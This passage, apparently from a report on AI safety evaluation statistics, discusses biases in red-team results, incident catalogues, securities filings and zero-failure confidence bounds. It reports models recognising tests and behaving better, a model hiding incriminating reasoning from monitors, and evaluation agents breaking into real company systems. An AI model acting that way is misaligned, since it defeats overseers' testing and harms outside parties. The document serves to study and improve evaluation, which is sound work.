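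AISI's Zero Energy test shows how much a cap on spending per run could affect results. In this simulated company network, which AISI built to be its hardest yet, agents try to take control of the research division's computers. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If AISI had capped each run at $100, it would have recorded at least half of these successes as failures.

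The older GPT-6 Astra solved the network in every run it completed, at a median cost of $429, but it may not have completed every run it started. If some runs ended early because the agent was stuck, leaving them out makes the success rate too high.

AISI describes the results as the minimum the models can do, and thinks that better software around the model, bigger budgets or a human guide could improve them. But the 12 out of 12 may well be too high as a forecast of attacks on real companies, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and a Windows security feature, and no security staff were watching the network. A misconfigured router also gave the agents a better starting position than the designers intended.

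Testers can measure how much their elicitation misses by trying it on a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur shows why this matters when a red-team campaign finds nothing. Suppose a procedure succeeds in 90% of campaigns against dangerous models and 10% of campaigns against acceptable ones. An unsuccessful campaign then has a probability of 0.1 if the model is dangerous and 0.9 if it is acceptable, so it divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the procedure succeeds against only 20% of dangerous models, the same result reduces those odds by just 11%. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them.

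### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect when it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, may behave differently during tests. If it behaves better during tests, the measured failure rate is too low for every population of real uses. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those. If its measured failure rate is 1%, its failure rate when it does not suspect a test would be 5%. Adding more tests of the same kind would not help, because the model would recognise most of those too.

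Test environments can reveal that they are tests. When AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, into a closed-off environment on its research platform, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of a staff member, despite countermeasures. Realistic tests are possible, at least for some models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a simulated coding environment whose records none of the tested models could reliably tell from real deployment data. The study still lists evaluation awareness among its limitations. A model that misbehaves only when it is confident it won't be caught could pass such a test simply because it was unsure.

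Awareness of being tested is harder to measure in newer models. OpenAI counts cases in which a model mentions its grading or monitoring in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The count misses cases in which a model notices a test but doesn't write that it has. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra is remarkably good at noticing evaluations and can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. The count may therefore be least reliable for models that can hide their awareness, which are the ones that most need checking.

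Awareness of the simulation can also push the failure rate up. An agent that thinks it is in a hacking game may attack a target it would leave alone if it believed the target was real. AISI names this awareness as the main limitation of its 29.2% figure and is unsure how far the agents in the 122 earlier runs thought they were in a fictional scenario. Its review of the transcripts and earlier incidents suggests that Astra could attempt such attacks outside a simulation, but AISI gives no rate for such attempts.

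### Which results reach the public

People outside a company see only the tests it chooses to publish. Suppose a developer runs ten suites of 100 prompts each on a model that fails 2% of the time. The chance that a given suite shows no failures is

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

and the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is about 76%. If the developer publishes only its best result, readers will usually see a perfect score. Researchers who invent attacks have the opposite incentive, since a high success rate makes their method look better.

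The size of this effect in AI testing is unknown because outsiders cannot count unpublished results. Kaur reviewed nine developer disclosures and found that only one gave a usable numerator and denominator. This shows poor reporting but does not prove that anyone hid bad results. Developers can also choose which published results to emphasize. Socket criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for presenting Astra as much better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol while leaving out the independent findings about supply-chain attacks. OpenAI did describe those findings in the model's system card, a longer document on its testing, so readers had to consult both to see the conflict.

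Several of these processes usually affect the same result. It is unsafe to assume that opposite biases cancel, because their sizes are rarely known. The table gives the usual direction of each bias. Deriving a bound from that direction also requires an assumption about how strong the selection is.

| Selection process | Effect on the estimate for ordinary use | Effect on the estimate for a determined attacker |
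|---|---|---|
| Searching for failures | Far too high | Too low if the attacker has more time or skill |
| Counting harmless prompts as harmful | Too high | Too high |
| Paying for successful attacks | Share of failures among submissions far too high | Number of weaknesses probably too low |
| Stopping at the first failure | Rate per attempt too high | Rate per attempt too high, but worse failures may go unseen |
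| Reusing public prompts | Lowers the failure rate if the model learned to refuse them | Too low for new wordings; capability scores too high |
| Dropping saturated tests | Raises the failure rate | Capability scores too low at first, because the new tasks are ones that models cannot yet do |
| Removing safeguards | Too high | Too high unless the attacker can also get round them |
| Weak elicitation | Usually little effect | Too low |
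| Models that recognise a test | Too low if they behave better, too high if they treat it as a game | The same |
| Publishing only some results | Too low if a developer picks its best scores | Too high if researchers publish only their most successful attacks |

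## How an AI incident comes to be publicly known

Before an AI incident enters a public catalogue, someone has to notice the harm and someone has to recognise that an AI system contributed to it. Then a person who knows about the incident has to disclose it, a journalist or researcher has to write about it, and an editor has to accept it into the catalogue.

Suppose that 60% of the incidents that reach each stage pass it. Of 1,000 incidents, people notice 600, connect 360 of those with AI and disclose 216. Journalists and researchers write about 130 of these, and editors record 78, so the reporting probability is

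π = 0.6^5 ≈ 0.078

The calculation works even if the stages are not independent, as long as each percentage refers only to incidents that have passed all the earlier stages.

Moderate differences between kinds of incident become very large when multiplied across stages. If spectacular incidents pass each of five stages 90% of the time and inconspicuous ones 30%, the catalogue will include 59% of the spectacular incidents and 0.24% of the inconspicuous ones. The threefold difference at each stage becomes a 243-fold difference in the catalogue. If such a catalogue lists equal numbers of both kinds, the inconspicuous kind is actually 243 times as common.

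### Where incidents drop out

People almost always notice a fatal car crash, but someone whom a screening program wrongly rejects for a job may never suspect an error. Developers also miss incidents. In July 2026, after reviewing past evaluation runs, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models that dated back to April.

Even an applicant who suspects a mistake may not connect it with AI, because the rejection letter need not mention a program. People also make the opposite error of blaming AI for things it did not do, as when an unreliable detection tool labels a genuine video as AI-generated. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to revise, reclassify or remove a record if later reporting undermines the claim about AI. Until someone does so, the database includes an event that was not an AI incident, so the number of records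 is not quite a guaranteed minimum for the number of real incidents.

The company that built or ran a system usually knows most about its failures and often has little reason to publicise them. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 incidents with companies' mandatory filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents there. Outsiders have to report the rest, but they seldom see what happens inside a private organisation.

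Journalists then decide which incidents to cover, and the developer's fame and the language of the first reports affect their choice. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 of the database's incidents to US-listed companies, and four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) accounted for 238 of them. Fame probably explains part of this concentration. But these companies also have enormous numbers of users, and the database lacks the exposure figures needed to separate the two explanations.

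The public's interest in AI also changes from year to year. Daniel Atherton told TIME that the growing number of recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. If the share of incidents passing each of the five stages rose only from 60% to 65.5%, the catalogue would grow by 55% even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

Atherton adds that only some of the incidents journalists cover reach the database. Someone has to submit the article, and an editor has to find time for it.

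### What the catalogues admit

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, is the record most often analysed in the studies discussed here. Its guide describes the entries as "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm", and the editors do not check every factual claim independently. They look for a specific event, an AI system without which the harm would probably not have happened in the same way, and at least one source that supports the essential claims. They normally leave out failures that occur only in testing, demonstrations of a weakness that nobody has exploited, and routine outages, even if thousands of users complain. A chatbot's false answer usually qualifies only if someone relies on it or it causes harm in some other way.

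Under the rule on near misses, editors can record a case in which a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but they usually leave out one in which the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked. The database therefore contains few cases of working safeguards, and nobody can use it to estimate how often safeguards work.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor that uses software to collect news stories in many languages. It finds far more incidents than the AI Incident Database, which had 362 for the whole of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics on AI, gives the monitor's count for January 2026 alone as 435.

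Allmendinger and colleagues pooled the OECD monitor with two hand-curated collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. After discarding the monitor's reports of hazards that had not yet harmed anyone and merging duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents dated from January 2016 to September 2026. Of these, 6,129 (68%) came from the monitor and apparently appeared in neither hand-curated collection. Human editors miss much of what the press covers, although some of the gap must come from differences in definition. The monitor also has gaps, because it cannot include incidents that the press never reported.

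The Loss of Control Observatory takes its cases from posts on X, so it can include an incident that no journalist has covered. In the example above, removing that stage would raise the reporting probability from 8% to 13%. However, the Observatory depends on people who use X and choose to post about what an AI system did.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) built *The Agent Incident Registry*, which covers AI agents, by searching 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, academic demonstrations, court records and the press. Merging duplicates reduced the 602 candidates they found to 487 records. Only 184 of these (38%) involved actual harm. Most of the others describe weaknesses that researchers reported to a vendor or demonstrated themselves.

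The two catalogues with published admission rules overlap only partly. Applied to five kinds of event, the rules give these results:

| Event | AI Incident Database | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a company's live database | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers show that an office assistant could leak data, but nobody loses any | Normally no | Yes, marked as a demonstration |
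| Criminals use a deepfake video to defraud investors | Yes | No |
| A conventional screening program unfairly rejects job applicants | Yes | No |
| A chatbot gives a wrong answer on which nobody relies | Normally no | No |

The registry gives a campaign one record however many people it affects, and editors of the AI Incident Database attach every report of an event to a single entry, though they may record a campaign and one notable part of it separately. The number of victims of a fraud could therefore double without changing the count in either catalogue.

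### What the Agent Incident Registry's counts measure

Kumar and colleagues state that no count in their paper estimates incidence, because the counts depend on who publishes. Their example is 336 records in which a generative AI system acted as an agent. Someone suffered harm in 24% of them. One independent research website contributed 75 of the records, and none of the 75 involved actual harm. Excluding that website's records would raise the share involving harm to 31%, with no change in how agents behaved, and excluding the ten largest sources would raise it to 40%.

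In the same 336 records, harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants, which act only at a user's request, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. This difference doesn't by itself show that autonomy is dangerous, because the two groups contain different shares of researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, which almost never involve harm. These made up 76 of the 83 records about assistants and 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous systems.

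Kumar and colleagues then reweighted the full catalogue so that each level of autonomy had the same mix of routes to disclosure. The shares became 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. The route by which events became public could therefore account for most of the apparent effect of autonomy, although some of the groups are too small for firm conclusions and autonomy may still make a difference.

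The registry's makers disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that could affect which events they collect and how they label them. One person assigned or settled the first set of labels, and a second person could see those labels while checking them. This kind of check can catch mistakes, but it doesn't measure how closely two people working separately would agree.

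### Three totals and a moving record

The AI Index reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025 from the AI Incident Database, an increase of 55%. The magazine Voice&Data reported an earlier Cybernews analysis that found 346 incidents for 2025 in the same database. Each figure is the number of entries the database held for that year when someone counted them.

Late entries could explain the 16 extra incidents for 2025. Editors date an incident by when the harm happened, if they can establish it, so an event from November 2025 that they add the following March raises the total for 2025. They added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025, and some of those events had come to light late or had waited to be processed (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*). They added another 108 in the next three months (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Stanford HAI warns that the totals for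 past years continue to change.

Late entry is the most likely explanation for the difference between 346 and 362, but nobody has published a reconciliation of the two figures. Editors can also correct a date, split an entry or merge two, and Cybernews may have applied its own criteria. Confirming that late entry is the cause would require both versions of the database.

Because incidents are recorded after a delay, a database undercounts the most recent year. Suppose editors will eventually record 400 incidents for each of two years, but have so far entered 90% of those for the earlier year and 70% of those for the later one. The database then contains 360 and 280 incidents, an apparent fall of 22%. To compare the years fairly, an analyst would count each year's incidents the same length of time after that year ended.

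The comparison in the AI Index may already come close to this. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) also gave 233 for 2024. If the next edition repeated that number, both years' totals had about the same time to collect late entries. If Stanford HAI counted 2024 again and got the same result, that year had an extra twelve months for late entries, and the number of incidents eventually recorded probably grew by somewhat more than 55%. Delay doesn't explain the rise in either case, but greater attention could, as the small changes in the five stages showed.

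A survey of organisations by Stanford HAI and McKinsey gives a partial check, because its results do not depend on press coverage. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of the organisations surveyed reported an AI incident. Among those, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share reporting one or two fell from 42% to 29%. This is some evidence of a real increase, though managers can report only what they noticed and are willing to admit. The increase could also reflect greater use of AI.

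Analysts cannot always measure the delay. Allmendinger and colleagues found a date for the start of the harm in 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents. For the other 865, they used the date under which a database listed the event, which may be the date of a lawsuit or a news article. Their main results held with either kind of date, but anyone estimating how long incidents take to become public would have to leave out nearly half the sample or guess when the harm began.

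### From the public record to securities filings

Companies listed in the United States must disclose material risks in their filings to investors. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Chincholikar and Chawla studied how often incidents that were already public could be found in these filings. They tried to link 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to US-listed companies. The database named only individuals or generic actors for 398 incidents, they could not confidently identify the organisation for another 400, and 243 involved private companies. After smaller exclusions, 307 incidents at 21 companies remained.

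For each incident, the paper searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months. The filings specifically described only four incidents (1.3%). For three more, they mentioned a directly related legal consequence but did not describe the incident. The other 300 (97.7%) fall into what the paper calls the disclosure shadow.

The filings did contain general warnings about AI for 278 of those 300 incidents, but only 84 of the warnings matched both the technology and the type of harm in the incident. An investor who read that AI systems "may produce errors" would not learn from this that an error had already occurred.

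Financial losses and formal proceedings seem to determine which incidents appear in the filings. The disclosed cases include losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car business. Severity had a less visible influence. Of the 42 incidents rated most severe, two appeared in the filings (4.8%), compared with five of the other 265 (1.9%). With only seven disclosures in total, the study could have detected only a very strong effect, so its results do not show that severity is irrelevant.

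The companies disclosed three of the seven incidents within six months and the other four within a year. Extending the search to two years found no others, so slow reporting is unlikely to explain the shadow. The 12-month period had not yet ended for 55 of the incidents, but among the 252 with a complete period, 97.2% were in the shadow, almost the same share as in the full set. That share stayed between 92.5% and 99.0% in all the variations of the analysis that Chincholikar and Chawla tried.

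These numbers do not show that any company broke the law, because an incident can harm people without being material to investors. They also cover only incidents in the AI Incident Database that the researchers could match to a listed company. The study started from that database, so it could not find incidents missing from it, whether or not a company had disclosed them.

Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for about half of their incidents. This is compatible with the other study's figure of 2.3%, because the two studies estimate different quantities. A company can warn investors about inaccurate chatbots in general without ever mentioning the chatbot that went wrong.

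The second study also shows which harms the materiality rule selects. Companies' filings covered the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information or democratic processes. In November 2024, for example, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm that the company's filings had already mentioned. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings mentioned no corresponding risk before or afterwards. Someone who used securities filings to judge which AI harms are common would mostly see those that cost companies money.

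### Legal reporting thresholds

Laws that require developers to report incidents replace the journalist's judgement with a written rule. If companies notice their incidents and obey the law, nearly all incidents above the law's severity threshold will reach the authorities, but those below it may never do so. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 incidents are serious enough to qualify. Even if companies reported all 20, the authority's files would contain no information about the other 980. If lawmakers then raised the threshold so that only ten qualified, the number of reports would halve without any improvement in safety.

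California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act both require developers to report certain serious incidents to authorities, but these reports are not necessarily public. The EU rules for high-risk systems, for example, direct reports to market surveillance bodies. An outsider who sees no published reports cannot tell whether there were no incidents, only incidents below the reporting threshold, or several that were reported confidentially.

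In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. A count of mandatory reports in California would therefore omit one of the year's best-known AI incidents, while a count of EU notifications would include it.

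The public learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July, and not through either law. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, according to its technical report of August 2026. Disclosure therefore depended on Hugging Face noticing the attack and being willing to announce it before OpenAI knew of its own role. A smaller target with no security team might have done neither. GovAI notes that people learned of other recent incidents in similar ways, from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had broken into, and voluntary announcements by AI firms.

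GovAI wants reporting duties to include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which implies that current rules do not reliably cover them. The AI Incident Database has a similar gap because its editors normally exclude failures confined to testing. If an agent escapes its restrictions in a laboratory and staff stop it before it reaches anyone outside, the event may appear in neither mandatory reports nor the database, even if it would help estimate the risk of another escape.

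## What a test with few or no failures shows if the sample is fair

Suppose the chat service keeps a complete log, picks conversations from it at random, and has reviewers who never make mistakes. That would remove every distortion described so far, but chance error would remain, and it can leave a wide range of possible rates when failures are rare.

A system's operational profile is the distribution of demands it meets in actual use, and a fair sample follows this profile. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that the chance of testers generating a given case must equal the chance of that case occurring in real operation. If 2% of the service's conversations are about medicines, about 2% of the test cases should be too. A fair sample of last month's conversations supports conclusions about this month only if neither the model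 nor the users' requests have changed much.

### The upper limit after a clean test

If the risk rate is θ and the cases are independent, the chance that n cases all pass is (1 − θ)^n. This chance shrinks as θ grows, and the usual upper limit is the rate at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a fair sample of 520 cases (the size of AdvBench) with no failures, the limit is

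1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057

or 0.57%, about one case in 174.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n when n is large. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for medicine in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations, and advised using it for more than 30 patients. The rule gives a limit of 0.58% for 520 cases. For ten cases it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

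The same equation gives the number of clean tests needed to rule out a given rate:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − θ)

Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 tests with no failures. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995, about ten times as many. Seven of the eight suites that Kaur reviewed have at least 299 items, but the largest has 2,100, which is too few to rule out 0.1%. Even if the chat service reviewed a random sample of 50,000 conversations and found nothing harmful, the upper limit on its rate of harmful conversations would be 0.006%, which allows for about 600 a month.

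In the classical sense, "95% confidence" that the rate is below a limit means that a system with a rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) contrasts this sense with the Bayesian one. People often take the phrase to mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, but that probability also depends on what people knew about the system before the tests.

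A test with a few failures still gives a useful upper limit, though a higher one. The upper limit after k failures is the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing k or fewer. One failure in 520 cases raises it from 0.57% to 0.91%. If the chat service had found its 40 harmful conversations in a random sample of 50,000, the upper limit would be about 0.10%, not far above the observed 0.08%.

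Testers have to fix the number of cases in advance, though. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 473 cases if there is one failure. Suppose testers plan on 299 cases, see one failure, and continue to 473 in the hope of seeing no more. Under this policy, a system with a true rate of 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time, because it has two chances to pass.

Comparing the failure rates of two models takes far more tests than setting an upper limit on the rate of one. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts per model, the chance is only 23%. So a developer with 520 prompts could have good grounds for saying that a new model fails less than 1% of the time, but almost no grounds for saying that it is safer than the old one.

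### Prompts that resemble one another

All these calculations assume the cases are independent. Test designers often write a few dozen templates and reword each several times, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Ten rewordings then provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. The same is true of real conversations if many come from the same user.

Survey statisticians measure the loss by the design effect,

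1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose that 520 prompts consist of 52 templates with ten versions each, and that ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, the 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones, and the upper limit after a clean test rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. If ρ were 1, so that all versions of a template always had the same outcome, the suite would amount to 52 tests and the limit would be 5.6%.

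The design effect is an approximation based on variance, and Kaur advises against using an effective sample size in the exact formula when reporting a result. A better method is to model how the failure rate varies between templates. The usual model, the beta-binomial, gives a limit of about 0.8% in the example with ρ at 0.1. The approximation was therefore too pessimistic, though ignoring the clusters was too optimistic.

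A test with no failures also provides no estimate of ρ, because every outcome is the same. The testers have to take a value from another model or an earlier test that did produce failures, or assume a high one.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

Someone who suspects that a model is unsafe should become less suspicious after a clean test. Kaur calculates how much less suspicious in a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security company. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and claims novelty only for what it implies about the design of evaluations.

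The calculation compares two possibilities. Suppose an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of cases and an acceptable one on half as many. The chance of passing 520 tests is 59.4% for the unsafe model and 77.1% for the acceptable one. Their ratio, called the likelihood ratio, is

0.594 / 0.771 ≈ 0.77

A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by this number. Someone who had put the probability that it is unsafe at 50% would lower it to 44%.

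The table repeats the calculation for other rates. In each row the acceptable model fails half as often as the unsafe one, and the two are equally likely before the test.

| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Chance that it passes 520 tests | Probability that the model is unsafe after a clean test | Clean tests needed to divide the odds by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 44% | 4,602 |
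| 0.01% | 94.9% | 49% | 46,049 |

A clean result becomes less informative as harm becomes rarer, because both unsafe and acceptable models will almost always pass. In the last row, a perfect score on 520 prompts provides almost no evidence that a model is acceptable. How much evidence a regulator needs depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as delaying an acceptable one, and the two kinds of model are equally likely before testing, a clean result has to divide the odds that the model is unsafe by 100. According to Kaur, this takes 915 tests for the first row and 92,097 for the last.

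The same method applies to a single failure. If an unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time, one failure in 520 tests multiplies the odds that the tested model is unsafe by about 1.5. If an unsafe model fails 1% of the time, the same result divides those odds by about seven, because an unsafe model would be expected to fail about five times.

For red-team campaigns, Kaur replaces the two failure rates with q₁, the chance that a campaign elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q₀, the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. After n independent campaigns without success, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

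[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

If q₁ and q₀ are equal, this factor is 1 and the result is uninformative, however skilled the red team is. Suppose a team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because its judge counts harmless answers as harmful. Five unsuccessful campaigns would divide the odds by 7.6. One unsuccessful campaign by a team with rates of 90% and 10%, like the procedure in the earlier example, would divide them by nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts in the table's middle row. An attack success rate gives at best q₁, which is 90% for both teams, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

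These values of q₁ and q₀ are invented, and Kaur has no measurements for any real procedure. Testers can estimate q₁ with a positive control. Estimating q₀ is harder because they would first need models known to be acceptable. A cautious tester can use the highest plausible value of q₀, which understates the strength of the evidence from a clean result.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kaur's calculation allows only two possible failure rates. A full Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible rate before testing, and updates it on the results. With few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on the prior, and assessors can rarely justify every detail of it. An engineer might have good reason to be 90% confident that a system fails on at most one case in 10,000, but no good reason to spread that 90% in any particular way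 across the rates in that range.

Researchers in software reliability developed conservative Bayesian inference for tests with few or no failures. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that he or she can defend. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim under test.

Suppose the engineer wants to claim, with 95% confidence after n clean tests, that the rate is at most one in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly one in 10,000. That is the highest rate the engineer's belief permits for a good system, so it makes a clean test as unlikely as possible if the system is good. It puts the remaining 10% just above one in 1,000, the lowest rate at which the claim is false, where a bad system has the best chance of passing every test. The confidence in the claim is then

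0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

and it reaches 95% after 830 clean tests. Any other prior that agrees with the engineer's statement would give at least as much confidence.

This is far fewer than the 2,995 tests that the classical method requires, because the engineer started 90% confident in a stricter limit than the one being claimed. An engineer who started with 50% confidence would need 3,270 clean tests, and one with 10% would need 5,710. The method is conservative only in how it fills in the missing parts of the prior, so it offers no protection if the stated 90% is too high. No number of clean tests could support a limit below one in 10,000, because the engineer has given no reason to think the rate is lower than that.

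Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to fatal accidents. They asked how many miles driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The classical answer was 275 million miles. An assessor who began 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million, and one who began 10% confident would need 476 million.

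The method can also show how much of a conclusion comes from the shape of a prior. Under the commonly used uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, 4,602 clean tests are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 cases will pass too. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of the rate, then distributed each probability within its range in the least favourable way. The number of clean tests needed rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they drew the boundaries. The lower figure of 4,602 had therefore depended largely on details of the prior that an assessor might be unable to defend.

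Salako and Muhammad also consider what to do after a failure. Developers often fix the fault and restart the count. This discards the earlier successes, but it is less cautious than keeping the whole record, including the failure, and assuming that the fix made no difference. Keeping the record raises the total number of tests needed for the same claim from 4,602 to 9,229 with the uniform prior, and from 46,861 to 52,320 with one of the conservative priors. A developer who patches a model and runs a fresh test of 4,602 cases is assuming that the patch worked and caused no new failures.

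Not everyone thinks assessors should choose the least favourable prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative", and that cautious figures can lead to worse decisions later. Suppose an old model fails on 0.4% of cases, and a new one has passed 520 tests and probably fails on about 0.1%. A service that used the upper limit of 0.57% as its estimate for the new model would keep the old one and probably harm more users. This is a good reason not to treat an upper limit as a best guess. But the candid approach needs a prior that other people will accept, and a developer and a regulator may start from very different ones. The least favourable prior, which Salako and Muhammad do not claim anyone holds, is useful when the developer has to convince the regulator, because it shows what follows from the beliefs they share.

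### Incomplete records and related outcomes

An assessor may know that a system failed without knowing how. Salako and Muhammad (August 2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study this problem in a monitor that decides whether a driverless car should continue or brake. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, but some records show only that it made a mistake. The study is a mathematical analysis with illustrative safety targets, so its numbers do not describe any real car.

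If the monitor has never failed, it makes no difference whether the record shows the kind of mistake, but after a single failure it can matter a great deal. In one of the study's scenarios, the monitor makes roughly 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. If the record shows which kind of mistake it was, restoring 95% confidence in the original claim takes about 10 trillion more correct decisions. If it doesn't, the same method requires only about a thousandth as many, so an assessor who knew less about the failure would regain confidence much sooner.

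The least favourable prior explains this. If the record shows that the monitor missed a danger, that prior can be one under which a good monitor almost never misses dangers and nearly all of its few failures are false alarms. The missed danger is then very strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the record shows only that the monitor failed, the prior cannot single out one kind of mistake, and the failure is weaker evidence. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would never miss a danger, one missed danger reduces confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it.

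The remedy is to repeat the calculation for every combination of mistakes that fits the record and use the lowest confidence. Two unclassified failures require three calculations, one each for two false alarms, two missed dangers, and one of each type. The same problem would arise if the chat service logged both privacy leaks and dangerous medical advice only as "policy violation". The study does not cover records that misclassify or omit failures.

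It also examines doubts about whether the results are independent. Clean results may come in long runs because conditions stay favourable, as when a car drives for weeks in good weather. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for this possibility, the conservative confidence in the monitor first rose as clean results accumulated, then fell towards zero. Even a small initial doubt about independence eventually caused this fall, though a smaller doubt delayed it.

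A long run of passed tests can count against a system if the outcomes may be correlated. In an example from Salako and Zhao's earlier work on correlated tests, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and wants to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. If a system fails on one demand in 100,000 and its outcomes are independent, its chance of passing a million tests is about 0.005%. A bad system, with a rate just above one in 10,000, has an almost 99.99% chance of passing them all if its outcomes are perfectly correlated, because it then passes either every test or none. A million clean results are therefore strong evidence for the bad system over the good one, even if the assessor initially thought the bad one very unlikely.

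Perfect correlation is an extreme assumption, and few assessors would lose confidence in a system because it kept working. But the result shows that repeating one kind of test cannot show whether the tests were too alike. Salako and Zhao mention two practical reasons why a long clean record might mislead. The test cases may be unusually easy, or whatever checks the answers may be missing failures. Assessors do not lose confidence in this way if they have grounds for thinking that the system might contain no faults. That belief may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant, but hardly for a large language model.

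### When the suite is not a sample of use

Every limit so far applies only to the population the testers sampled from. A numerical example shows how far the rate in use can exceed such a limit when, as in Kaur's proof, all the harm comes from inputs that the test almost never samples.

Suppose the testers draw 520 prompts at random from a large pool they have written themselves. The model always fails in very long conversations and never fails otherwise. Only one prompt in 10,000 in the pool involves a very long conversation, but 90% of real use does. The chance that the test contains no such prompt is

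0.9999^520 ≈ 0.949

so the model will probably pass with a perfect score. The testers calculate an upper limit of 0.57%, which is correct for their pool, where the true rate is 0.01%. The rate in use is 90%.

Drawing 50,000 prompts from this pool would almost certainly expose the problem. But if very long conversations made up only one in 10 million prompts in the pool, this larger test would probably miss them too, even if they made up 99% or 99.9% of real use. However many tests are run, there is a possible case in which the model would probably pass them all and still fail nearly every time in use.

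Public suites differ measurably from ordinary requests, as Kaur's comparison of their texts showed, so testers cannot assume a close match. To turn the 0.57% into a limit on the rate in use, they need an assumption that links the two populations, for example that no kind of conversation is more than ten times as common in use as in the pool. The limit for use would then be 5.7%, whereas without any such assumption it is 100%.

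## Bounds that assume nothing about selection

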